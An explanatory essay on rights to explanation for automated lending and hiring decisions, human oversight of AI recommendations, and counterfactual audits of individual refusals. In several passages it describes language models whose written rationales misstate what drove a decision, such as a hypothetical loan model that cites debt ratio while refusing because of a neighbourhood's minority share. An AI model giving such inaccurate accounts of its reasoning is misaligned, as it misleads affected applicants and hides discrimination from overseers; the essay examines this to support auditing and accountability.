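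Article 18(8) applies when a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. The borrower can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. The borrower can also express a view and ask for a review. Górski points out that this right is easier to use than the GDPR's, because automated processing need only be "involved". The borrower would therefore keep the right even if a loan officer carefully reviewed the assessment.

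The content of the explanation is less clear. Górski lists possibilities ranging from a bare statement that the lender used AI to a full mathematical description of the model. But an explanation of the processing's "effects on the decision" should surely at least identify factors that had an effect.

Suppose Victor also asks the Irish company for a €15,000 car loan, and the same model refuses him for the same hidden reason. A letter about his debt ratio would not explain the effect of the processing. It would also conceal that the company used a figure it should not have used. Article 18(3) limits the assessment to relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, and the share of minority residents in Victor's neighbourhood is not a fact about his finances.

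Victor cannot use this right for his mortgage, because the directive does not cover loans secured on a home. Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, and Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring because the directive does. That reasoning applies to the car loan but not to the mortgage. For the mortgage, Victor has the GDPR, and he may eventually have Article 86 for anything the GDPR leaves out.

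### "The main elements of the decision"

Article 86 entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Wendehorst and Dorffner list a refusal to interview a candidate among the decisions it could cover.

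Neither phrase refers to the model's logic, so Carrow could argue that Article 86 covers only its own decision. An employer can say why it rejected someone without knowing how software produced a score. The Act also places the duty on the deployer, which knows its hiring procedure much better than it knows the model. Grozdanovski (2025), writing about evidence of discrimination in recruitment, distinguishes the logic behind an AI system's output from a person's reasons for relying on it. Carrow would say it owes Joan only the reasons. It could write that software scored her application, that a recruiter reviewed the score, and that she had not used PayLine recently.

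This argument works if the recruiter decided on those grounds. But Article 86 applies only to a decision made on the basis of the system's output, and Recital 171 refers to decisions based "mainly" on it. If Carrow relied on the score of 58 heavily enough for Article 86 to apply, the score is a main element of the decision, and so is whatever lowered it most. Under the recital, the explanation should also give people a basis for exercising their rights. Carrow's letter might send Joan to a PayLine course, but it would not tell her that she lost points for the time she spent caring for her father, a fact that might support a discrimination claim.

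For decisions like Joan's, the reply is more convincing. Carrow's view fits better where the score was one consideration among several, and Wendehorst and Dorffner think Article 86 covers some of those cases too. They read it as covering any use of a system that could, by its nature, significantly influence the outcome. Otherwise, they argue, the article would add almost nothing to the GDPR after *SCHUFA*. In such a case the main elements would include the recruiter's own reasons, which Carrow would have to get from the recruiter, not the model.

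The table shows how four possible answers to Joan would fare under the two laws, given that her score decided the outcome.

| Carrow's answer | "Procedure and principles actually applied" (GDPR) | "Main elements of the decision" (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|
| "Other candidates more closely matched our needs." | Fails. It mentions none of her data. | Fails |
| The model's sentence about PayLine | Fails. It omits the factor that cost her most. | Probably fails for the same reason |
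| The model's weights and computer code | Fails. She could not understand them. | Fails. They are not clear or meaningful to her. |
| "You scored 58 and needed 70. Without the fourteen-month gap you would have scored 74." | Probably passes, if Carrow also describes the data and the procedure | Probably passes, if Carrow also explains the recruiter's part |

Some scholars doubt that deployers can give such an answer. In MediaLaws' *The AI Act's Right to Explanation*, Demková (2024) criticises Article 86 for leaving out the provider, which knows how the system works. Dirutigliano and Baldini agree, and advise deployers to obtain the provider's information by contract, although many will have little bargaining power. This information is even harder to get with a language model, because the deployer's software vendor may rent the model from another company and know little about it.

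This is a weakness in the Act, but it matters less for a language model than it may seem. Carrow can remove the gap from Joan's résumé and run it through the model again without seeing inside the model. To do that, it needs the prompt, the settings and access to the same version, and it should ask for these in the contract.

Grozdanovski argues that rejected candidates may find Article 86 of the AI Act easier to use than Article 22 of the GDPR, because its conditions are less demanding and it covers more information. He also warns that neither article gives people information automatically. Joan has to request it, and she can only do so if she knows there is something to ask about.

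### Doubts about technical explanations

Scholars have recently questioned whether even accurate explanations drawn from a model can satisfy these rights. Górski warns of a "regulatory fiction", in which companies comply on paper but people learn nothing they can use. He cites experiments in which lawyers saw the words that had most influenced a model's classification of a text and were unsure how to interpret them. He adds that banks tend to use explanation methods to improve their models, so the methods suit engineers better than borrowers.

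*An Uninterpretable Right* locates the trouble in a mismatch between legal and machine reasoning. It calls rights to an explanation reassuring but ultimately misleading.

Much of this criticism is about numbers that laypeople cannot interpret. A language model's rationale is easier to understand, but it may be inaccurate, and "actually applied" requires an explanation to be both clear and accurate. For example, "Lacks recent hands-on experience with PayLine, which the role requires" is short and specific, and it refers to the job requirements, as a legal justification would, but it may not be the model's actual reason.

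The method the Court suggested also has critics. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) examines whether statements such as "a loan would have been approved if income were $5,000 higher" help someone contest a decision. To contest a decision, in their sense, she needs enough information to demand that the decision-maker revoke it. Contesting differs from recourse, which concerns getting a better result next time.

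They think a statement about what would have changed the result is a poor way to discover an error in the data or the calculation, and that the information a person needs may be too complex for the statement or fall outside it. If Carrow's software had misread Joan's dates and recorded a gap of forty months, she might learn that a shorter gap would have got her an interview, but not that the software had the wrong number.

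The company also chooses which change to report. Lakemont's sister company might truthfully tell Victor that the model would have approved a much smaller mortgage, and never mention the neighbourhood. Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people choose a limited number of changes to test themselves. Victor could test a debt ratio of 38%, see that the model would still refuse him, and then test a different address.

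## Human reviewers who adopt the model's reasons

Carrow and Lakemont could answer most of these legal problems by saying that a person made the decision, so the reasons that count are that person's. The law partly supports this answer. US credit rules accept facts that an underwriter actually reviewed, and under the *SCHUFA* ruling, a score counts as the decision only if the company draws strongly on it.

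Whether the answer is true depends on what the reviewer would have done if the model's output had been different. Suppose Carrow's recruiter had seen a score of 74 and the sentence "Nine years of payroll work, a strong match", with Joan's PayLine experience just as old. If the recruiter would have agreed with that too and invited Joan to an interview, then she rejected her because of the model's output, not the age of Joan's PayLine experience.

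### How the model's words get into the file

For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiters who used generative AI at work. The recruiters overwhelmingly felt in control, and one said, "I'm the deciding factor, right?" But they described using AI to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring guides, and then to summarise how candidates had done.

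One recruiter had a chatbot summarise parts of an interview and entered the summary in the candidate's scorecard. She also said she could "almost blindly" advance the 15% of applicants that an AI agent had approved, and that she still felt in control because she was responsible for the outcome. Another recruiter put AI summaries in candidates' files for the hiring manager. Full transcripts existed, but he said people very rarely went back to them.

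The researchers contacted 560 people to find most of these volunteers, so the interviews can't show how common such habits are. They do show how a model's text can be mistaken for a person's judgment. A hiring manager who opens the scorecard may take the summary for the recruiter's own view and agree with it. The file then seems to contain two people's opinions, although both rest on the same model output.

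### How far a recommendation moves a reviewer

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) measured how biased recommendations affected 528 people who screened résumés for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, two of them white and two from one other racial group. The fifth was plainly unqualified, so anyone paying attention had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

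For high-status jobs, participants without AI recommendations favoured the white candidates about 49% of the time. The figure rose to 90% when a simulated AI recommended only the white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only the other two. When the AI's bias was milder, participants favoured each group about as often as the AI did. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor were 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only the others.

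The participants came from an online panel, and because the candidates were equally good, following the AI didn't mean rejecting a better one. A recruiter who sees a clearly strong applicant might resist more. But the AI in this experiment gave no reasons for its recommendations, so a model does not need a persuasive rationale to change what people choose. Participants could also have defended almost any choice afterwards by citing something true from a résumé.

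Expertise only partly protects reviewers from following a wrong AI suggestion. The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The EU's duty to assign oversight to competent, trained people therefore addresses only part of the problem.

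### Whether a rationale helps people catch errors

A written rationale might help reviewers notice when the model is wrong by giving them something to check. It might also just make them more likely to agree with the model, whether or not it is right. Experiments can separate these effects by counting how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) gave people science and mathematics problems that most could not solve, along with answers from a model that was right half the time. Of five groups of 25 people, one saw only the answers and the others saw different kinds of explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced and gave them advice that was right 75% of the time.

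| Study | What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palod and colleagues | Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Palod and colleagues | Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Palod and colleagues | Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Mishra and colleagues | Advice without an explanation | 69.9% | 60.0% |
| Mishra and colleagues | Advice with an explanation | 74.6% | 62.3% |

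In both studies, one-sided explanations made people accept more right answers without helping them reject wrong ones. People also accepted slightly more wrong answers, but these increases could be due to chance. The first study's promising result for two-sided explanations also needs to be replicated, because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers.

Palod and colleagues also asked participants whether the explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments, the highest rate for any type of explanation, and for only 56.5% of the original reasoning texts. But a different model had written the one-sided arguments after seeing the answers, so they could not have been a record of the AI's reasoning.

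The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from medicine. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Some of this gain may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its steps and 75% when it did not. When the researchers kept only the cases where the advice was equally good in every format, the benefit of the reasoning was no longer significant.

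The radiologists also paid little attention to whether the reasoning was correct. When the diagnosis was right, they accepted it 90.8% of the time when the step-by-step explanation was correct and 94.0% of the time when it was incorrect. They may have recognised a good diagnosis from the images and ignored a bad argument for it. That would be sensible medical practice, but if a hospital then filed the model's explanation as the doctor's reasoning, the record would misstate how the doctor reached a correct decision.

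*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises research finding that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. The recruiter can easily check the PayLine sentence against the résumé, but that check doesn't show whether old PayLine experience is a good enough reason to reject someone with nine years of payroll work.

A recommendation can also change how much evidence a person requires. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people look at sets of 16 words and decide whether a given theme was present. They measured each person's threshold as

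c = −½ [ Z(H) + Z(F) ]

where H is the share of real themes the person accepts, F is the share of false themes the person accepts, and Z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A lower c means that the person accepts a theme on weaker evidence. Suppose one person accepts 70% of real themes and 30% of false ones, while another accepts 80% and 42%. If half the themes are real, both are right about 70% of the time, but c is 0 for the first person and −0.32 for the second.

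Compared with people who had no AI, those who saw a recommendation had a threshold 0.19 lower, and those who also saw an explanation and signs of the AI's uncertainty had one 0.34 lower. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, so an employer that monitored only its recruiters' accuracy could miss that they had begun to reject people on weaker evidence. People who could explore the evidence with AI tools but saw no recommendation had roughly the same threshold as people without AI.

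### People also explain their choices after the fact

A defender of Carrow could reply that recruiters never reliably reported their own reasons. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. They said they had chosen based on quality, and when the researchers suggested that position might have mattered, nearly all denied it.

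In a 2005 experiment on *choice blindness*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographed faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but sometimes used a conjuring trick to switch it for the other one. People noticed at most about a quarter of the switches. When they missed one, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by citing features found only in the face they had rejected.

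*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) compares such findings with those on unfaithful model rationales, because in both cases a convincing reason may not identify what produced the choice. The comparison supports the lenders' argument that software should not be held to a stricter standard than underwriters.

The usual reply is that a person can answer questions, follow a rule, and write down reasons before seeing the recommendation. Questioning is the weakest of these safeguards, because a person who misunderstands her own choice will probably sincerely misdescribe it again when questioned. It can still bring out facts, such as whether she opened the résumé before she saw the score.

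Checking whether a person follows her stated rule works better because it doesn't depend on self-knowledge. If Carrow's recruiter says that PayLine experience more than three years old rules a candidate out, Carrow can look for candidates she interviewed whose experience was equally old. A single manager's exception wouldn't prove much, but a dozen such interviews would show that she doesn't apply the rule. Carrow can test its model the same way with less effort, so this safeguard doesn't give people an advantage over the model.

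If the recruiter writes her reasons before seeing the model's output, they cannot have come from it. Only a separate human judgment can provide this safeguard. It rules out the model's influence, which is the problem Carrow has added to the old ones, but her reasons may still be a post hoc justification of her own first impression. She may have disliked the employment gap herself and written about PayLine because it sounded more respectable.

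The choice-blindness experiments also count against the defence they seem to support. A recruiter who sees the model's "reject" and then has to write a reason is much like the participants who were handed the wrong photograph, except that she knows the choice came from the model. If people can readily justify a choice they did not make, a good reason written by the recruiter is weak evidence that she made the decision herself.

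### Four ways to arrange the review

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) warns that human review is "not a cost-free oracle" and recommends randomised comparisons of people working alone, with a prediction, and with a prediction plus a rationale linked to evidence. Carrow could choose among four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Cost | What the record can prove |
|---|---|---|
| The recruiter reads the résumé and writes a decision with reasons, then sees the model's output | A full reading of every résumé | What she thought before the model could influence her, and whether she then changed her mind |
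| She sees the score but no rationale | Some time to find her own reasons | That the words are hers, but not that the decision is |
| She sees the score and the rationale | The least time | That she saw the model's reason and accepted it |
| A second person reads the résumé with no model output and no notes from the first | Another person's time | Whether someone uninfluenced by the model reaches the same decision, but not why the first person did |

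*Reasons first* gives the most useful record, especially when the recruiter changes her mind. Suppose she writes "Nine years of payroll, PayLine rusty but she can relearn it, interview", then sees the score of 58 and rejects Joan. The file now shows that the score changed the outcome. Carrow cannot honestly give rusty PayLine skills as the recruiter's reason, because she had already considered them and decided to interview Joan anyway. Carrow has to find out what lowered the score.

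*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) used this order in an experiment for the same purpose. When a person's final choice matches the recommendation, only a choice recorded before they saw it can show whether they followed it or would have chosen the same thing anyway.

The order of reading matters even if the reviewer doesn't write down a decision first. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of product reviews affected people's opinions much more when people read them before the reviews than after. The reviews had the same effect in either position. If the recruiter will read both the résumé and the model's sentence, she should read the résumé first.

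However, people who make a judgment first can still be influenced by the recommendation. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave an estimate, saw an AI's estimate and then gave a final one. For the same initial estimate, an AI estimate 10 points higher was associated with a final estimate about 4.4 points higher, and the association was stronger under time pressure. According to *AI Watchdog*, committing to a judgment first generally reduces overreliance more dependably than explanations do. But three measures meant to force more careful thought failed in a study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

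Having reviewers write their reasons before they see the AI's advice may also reduce the benefit of that advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when they came before the doctors had formed a view, but made little difference afterwards. A hospital might reasonably care more about getting the diagnosis right than about recording whether the doctor or the AI reached it, while an employer that must defend its reasons has more to gain from that record.

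*A score without a rationale* stops the recruiter from copying the model's sentence, but Wilson and colleagues found large effects from recommendations given without reasons. The recruiter may write her own post hoc reason for the model's decision. This can be worse for Carrow than copying, because the wording would not reveal that the decision came from the model.

Reviewers usually get *a score with a rationale*, and requiring them to write something improves this arrangement. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave 129 students eight AI suggestions for improving a research proposal, four of them deliberately flawed. Students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion accepted 65% of the flawed ones. Those who also had to justify each decision accepted 41% of the flawed ones and slightly more of the sound ones.

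The justifications were much less impressive than the decisions. When students accepted a flawed suggestion, they most often wrote something vague, such as "worth adding", and some repeated the benefits claimed in the AI's output. Carrow could sensibly require its recruiters to write justifications because doing so may make them think, but it should not assume that the justifications are a good account of their reasoning.

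*A second reader* takes the most time if Carrow uses one for every rejection. At a minute per résumé, roughly the pace Wilson and colleagues allowed, 1,000 résumés would take almost 17 hours, but a random tenth would take under two. Two competent recruiters often disagree without any AI, so one disagreement about Joan would prove little. Carrow would need to check whether second readers disagree more often with colleagues who saw the model's output than with colleagues who did not.

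### Signs of independent review in the file

Most deployers will have no record of the reviewer's first decision, so they will have to look for other signs that she exercised judgment. The software may log how long she spent, what she opened and how often she departed from the recommendation.

*Time spent* is most informative when it is very short. A recruiter who rejects Joan four seconds after opening her file has not read nine years of work history. Longer times are ambiguous. In the experiment by Tao and colleagues, students who had to write justifications but accepted all eight suggestions took a median of 123 seconds, while students who wrote no justifications but chose selectively took 121 seconds. Two minutes could therefore be spent justifying automatic acceptance or weighing the suggestions. A recruiter may also leave a file open while doing something else.

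*Evidence opened* can likewise rule out a check but not confirm one. If nobody opened the interview transcript, nobody checked the AI summary against it. But if the log shows that the recruiter opened Joan's résumé, she may only have looked for the PayLine date that the model had mentioned. The log is more useful if it also records the order of events, since a recruiter who opened the résumé before the score appeared at least had a chance to form her own view.

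*Overrides*, where the reviewer rejects the model's recommendation, don't necessarily show good judgment. Colorado requires that a reviewer not default to the system's output, so deployers may be tempted to count overrides as evidence of independence. Mishra and colleagues' participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of cases, but in about two-thirds of those the advice had been right. They overrode about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice, so they could tell the difference, though not well. Accepting all the advice would have made them right 75% of the time, and no group did better than 67%.

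Poor judgment can therefore raise the override rate, and a good model can lower it. A target for overrides would be harmful, because recruiters could meet it by reversing a few decisions at random. Carrow would learn more from which recommendations recruiters reversed and whether their reasons referred to anything the model had left out.

The wording of a reviewer's note is another clue to whether its reason came from the model. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, tested whether a classifier could distinguish the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment from those of doctors who had not. The classifier did little better than chance, which suggests that the doctors were not copying the assessments. Carrow could run the same comparison on its recruiters' notes. But a reviewer can adopt a reason without adopting its wording.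 "Agree, PayLine too long ago" shares only one word with the model's sentence, and without "Agree" it could pass for the recruiter's own idea.

Carrow could test this more directly by doing what the experimenters did and giving recruiters some invented applications in which the model's recommendation is deliberately wrong. Half the recruiters could see a strong candidate with a score of 58 and a criticism, and the other half could see the same candidate with a score of 74 and praise. If both groups agreed with the recommendation they saw and cited the model's reason, Carrow should stop describing the reasons in its real files as its recruiters' own.

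## Checking a stated reason by changing the applicant's file

Carrow can test its recruiters with invented applications and its model with real ones. A *counterfactual test* means changing one fact in an applicant's file and running the system again to see whether the decision changes. Researchers use these tests to measure how faithful a model's rationales are on average, but a deployer can also use one to check the reason given for a single refusal.

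### Testing one refusal

Suppose Lakemont wants to check the reasons for Victor's refusal before it writes his notice. It could proceed like this:

1. Run the original file 50 times with the same model version, prompt and settings as the real decision, starting a fresh conversation each time.
2. List the factors that the rationale cites and check that each one is in the file.
3. For each cited factor, write a version of the file that repairs it and changes nothing else. Run that version 50 times.
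4. Do the same for factors that the rationale does not cite, including any that could stand in for race, sex, age or another protected trait.
5. Compare the refusal rates.

The second step takes some care because a rationale can mention a factor without citing it as a reason. "His income is adequate, but his debts are too high" cites only the debts as a reason. Luo and colleagues had a second model check their rationales for planted hints, and told it to count a hint only if the rationale relied on it to support the answer.

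Victor's prompt contains eight facts about him, his loan and his neighbourhood. The model cited his credit history and debt ratio as its reasons. Lakemont can rule out credit history without running a test, because it is not one of the eight facts. To test the debt ratio, Lakemont changes it from 44% to 38%, below its ceiling of 43%. It then restores the ratio and replaces the neighbourhood's minority percentage with the figure for the other part of the city.

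| Version of Victor's file | Refusals in 50 runs | Refusal rate | Fall from the original | Standard error of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46 | 92% | | |
| Debt ratio repaired (cited) | 45 | 90% | 2 points | 5.7 points |
| Minority percentage changed (not cited) | 27 | 54% | 38 points | 8.0 points |

The standard error shows how much a result typically varies by chance. If a model refuses a file with probability p, its refusal rate over n runs has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, use the same formula for the share of reruns in which a model's answer changes. The variances of two rates add, and the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum:

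debt ratio: √(0.92 × 0.08/50 + 0.90 × 0.10/50) = 0.057

minority percentage: √(0.92 × 0.08/50 + 0.54 × 0.46/50) = 0.080

In roughly 95% of such tests, the true difference lies within about two standard errors of the measured difference. For the debt ratio, that range runs from a fall of 13 points to a rise of 9. For the minority percentage, it is a fall of between 22 and 54 points.

Lakemont could then record: "The model assessed each version of the application 50 times. It refused the original in 92% of runs. Lowering the debt ratio to 38% made no measurable difference (90%), but changing the neighbourhood's minority percentage reduced refusals to 54%."

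Lakemont has no basis for telling Victor that his debt ratio was the main reason. It also could not claim that the debt ratio had no effect, because 50 runs cannot rule out an effect of several points. Nor could it claim that Victor would have got the loan if the minority percentage alone had been different, since the model still refused the file with that change in 27 of 50 runs.

If a system produces scores, the deployer should compare average scores as well as decisions. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5. When the same model gave only a yes or no, it shortlisted every version every time.

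Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, first tried to find biased decisions by calculating how much of each score came from protected traits. This method did worse than chance at finding the decisions those traits had changed, because it ignored how close each applicant was to the passing score. So for Joan, Carrow should record both that recent PayLine experience adds 5 points and that those points do not get her to the passing score of 70.

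### Where the test can mislead

Fifty runs can reveal a large effect but may miss a small one. To reduce the standard error for the debt ratio to 2 points, Lakemont would need about 410 runs of each version. If its settings make the model give the same answer every time, more runs will not help, and Lakemont should try several repaired values, such as 42%, 40% and 38%. It could also make an edit that should not affect the decision, such as changing the application number. If that shifts the refusal rate by 10 points, a 10-point shift from another edit is only weak evidence that the edited fact influenced the decision.

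Some edits change more than the deployer intends. Closing Joan's employment gap, for example, also gives her more experience. To separate the two effects, Carrow could write another version of her file that keeps the gap but starts her first job fourteen months earlier. If that version still scores 58, the extra experience probably doesn't explain why she scores 74 without the gap.

Software that edits files can also make mistakes. Luo and colleagues used a model to edit questions, but it often mixed up which answer referred to which person, so they relabelled the people "Person 1" and "Person 2". A deployer should compare each edited file with the original line by line.

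Facts can also depend on one another. If Victor earned 16% more and his debts stayed the same, his debt ratio would fall from 44% to 38%. A file with the higher income and the old ratio describes someone who has also taken on more debt. Lakemont can test either version, but it should record which one it used.

Protected traits can affect a decision through facts that look legitimate. Barach trained a model on US census data, using high income as a stand-in for being hired, and then set the markers of sex, race and age to those of the advantaged groups. This changed 8% of the decisions. Reversing all of those decisions raised women's selection rate from 8% to only 45% of men's, partly because education and working hours also differ between the sexes. The model was a logistic regression, so these percentages do not carry over to language models. But Lakemont could miss similar effects if it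 changed the minority percentage and left in other facts that differ between racial groups.

Changing one factor at a time also cannot detect factors that matter only in combination, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose that changing only the neighbourhood's relative income reduces refusals from 92% to 88%, changing only the other neighbourhood figure reduces them to 54%, and changing both reduces them to 6%. The separate falls total 42 points, but the combined fall is 86, so testing each figure alone would miss about half the neighbourhood's effect.

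If two facts are each enough for a refusal, improving only one will change nothing, so both will look irrelevant when tested separately. Victor's debt ratio was not enough for a refusal by itself, because the model approved the version with both neighbourhood figures changed in 47 of 50 runs, with the ratio still at 44%. Testing every combination of eight facts would take 2⁸ = 256 versions and 12,800 runs, so it makes more sense to change related facts as a group.

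Testing many factors also produces false alarms. If none of Victor's eight facts mattered and the tests were independent, there would still be a 34% chance that at least one would appear significant at the usual 5% level. With 40 facts from a résumé, the chance would be 87%. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. With eight tests, a difference must then exceed about 2.7 standard errors to count as significant, and the minority percentage's effect still does, at 4.7. Lakemont should also choose its edits before it sees any results. Otherwise it could keep trying lower debt ratios until one made the cited reason look important.

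The hardest factors to catch are those nobody thinks to vary, such as the order of the facts or a phrase in a cover letter. Barach acknowledges that the audit misses any stand-in for a protected trait that the auditor does not list. As a broader check, a deployer could delete at once all the facts that the model's stated reason doesn't cite. If the refusal rate changes, at least one of those facts probably matters, and the deployer can restore them in groups to find out which. However, removing so much from the file may itself affect the model's decisions.

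### Hidden assumptions about useful reasons

Even an accurate test may not give an applicant a useful explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed telling people what would have changed a decision. Ideally, the statement would describe the "closest possible world" with a different outcome, the one that differs least from the actual one.

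Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, criticise both these statements and the principal reasons in US credit notices, because both highlight a few factors and leave out the rest. They argue that the usefulness of such explanations depends on four assumptions:

- *A change in a factor corresponds to something a person can do.* A borrower who needs a higher income might take a better-paid job. But changing jobs also shortens his length of employment, and the lender might refuse him again for that.
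- *A lender can put different factors on one scale using only its own data.* One lender's data might equate a year in a job with $5,000 of income, and another's with $10,000. They could then give the same person different reasons, and neither scale reflects how hard each change would be for him.
- *The decision can be treated separately from the rest of a person's life.* Someone who needs a new job for its health insurance should not stay in the old one to improve a loan application.
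- *The model is stable, responds in one direction and gives a yes or no.* Lenders retrain their models. A model may prefer two to four years in a job to five or more. A borrower who follows the advice may also find that he qualifies only at a high interest rate.

Wachter and colleagues proposed addressing the problem of retraining by treating the explanation as a promise. If an applicant made the recommended change, the lender would have to approve the loan even if its model had since changed.

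Much of this criticism concerns advice about the future rather than the cause of a past decision. Joan cannot remove a gap from her past, but she can still learn that it was the reason she was not interviewed. The problem of scale also affects the test, because the size of an effect depends on the size of the edit. Refusals might have fallen if Lakemont had cut Victor's debt ratio to 10%. Lakemont sensibly chose 38% because its own policy accepts that figure, but the record should state this choice.

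Barocas and colleagues also point out that principal reasons and counterfactual explanations have different purposes. A principal reason is meant to show applicants what counted heavily against them, even if they cannot change it. A counterfactual explanation usually cites whatever is easiest to change, so it may conceal that a decision depended on race. Lakemont should test the facts that might have affected the decision, whether or not Victor could change them.

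Companies can choose what to disclose to suit their own interests, so Barocas and colleagues want them at least to disclose how they generate their explanations. That would let Victor see whether Lakemont had tested anything besides his debt ratio. They also suggest exploring a legal duty to give explanations in the applicant's best interest, like a lawyer's duty to a client. Such a duty would be much harder to impose on a lender, which has its own interest in which loan an applicant takes.

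### Why attribution methods do not settle the matter

A deployer could use an *attribution method* such as SHAP instead of editing facts one at a time. These methods score how much each part of the input contributed to the output, but different methods often give different scores for the same decision.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had encountered disagreements between explanations. One had seen two explanations of the same loan denial, with a bankruptcy counting towards the denial in one and against it in the other. The researchers then compared six explanation methods on several kinds of data. Disagreement was generally worse for credit files with 20 facts than for criminal justice files with seven, and worse still for news text. In 86% of responses to a follow-up survey, people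 either resolved disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve them.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns against reading too much into these comparisons, since many of the methods calculate different quantities and should not be expected to agree. It recommends first checking that the methods explain the same output and use the same settings. This is useful for researchers, but a lender with two conflicting lists still has to decide which one describes its reasons.

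Language models make this harder. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) describes how attribution methods can favour particular words or positions in the text. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, applied one method to one model's answers to 120 short questions. The method ranked the prompt's words quite differently depending on which of three measures of the model's preference for the same output word was used, with rank correlations of 0.47 to 0.62.

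A language model's own earlier words are also part of its input. In Nguyen's experiment, these words received 29% of the attribution, compared with 25% for the user's question. Victor's model wrote "deny" before it wrote the numbers of its reasons. If Lakemont applied an attribution method to the number 1, the word "deny" might receive much of the attribution. That would help explain why the model wrote the reason, but not why it refused the loan.

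Asking the model to score the factors is no substitute for changing the file. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, asked four small models whether each factor in three financial tasks had a positive, negative or neutral effect. The models' answers matched the direction measured with SHAP between 25% and 57% of the time; guessing would match about 33% of the time. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) compared the factors that models rated as important with the changes they proposed to reverse an answer. The two agreed poorly for ChatGPT-5 and Llama-3.1, but better for Claude-4.6.

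Lakemont's test also depends on choices, but its result is easier to check. The result is a count of refusals for a particular file, and another analyst can repeat the test without the model's weights. SHAP can also work without the weights, but AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues needed about 440 model calls to explain one loan with 21 factors, and the result still depended on which typical borrowers they used for comparison.

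### Which refusals to test

Suppose Lakemont refuses 2,000 applications a year. A full test like Victor's takes ten versions of the file: the original, one for each of the eight facts, and one with both neighbourhood figures changed. At 50 runs each, that is 500 runs per applicant.

| Refusals tested | Runs per year | What Lakemont learns |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 1,000,000 | Whether there is evidence for each stated reason |
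| A random 200 | 100,000 | How often stated reasons fail the test |
| The 20 that applicants contest | 10,000 | Whether those 20 applicants received a supported reason |

A random sample is good for evaluating the system. If the stated reason fails in 30 of 200 cases, the estimated failure rate is 15%, with a standard error of 2.5 points. Lakemont could then estimate that about 270 of the other 1,800 refusals have the same problem, but it would not know which ones. Since US credit law requires accurate reasons in every notice, a sample cannot replace a check on each refusal.

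Testing only contested refusals takes the least work, but it would probably miss Victor's case. His debt ratio is above the ceiling, so he has little reason to suspect that the notice is wrong. By the time someone complains, the vendor may have withdrawn the model version that made the decision.

A reasonable compromise is to run a short test on every refusal and full tests on a random sample, all contested cases, and any case where the short test finds a problem. The short test would run the model on the original file, a version with the cited factors repaired, and a version with all known stand-ins for protected traits changed together. At 150 runs per applicant, this would take 300,000 runs a year. Barach's results suggest that this kind of first pass can be useful. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts found 55% of the applicants whom the model had rejected because of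 protected traits, compared with 6% for a random review.

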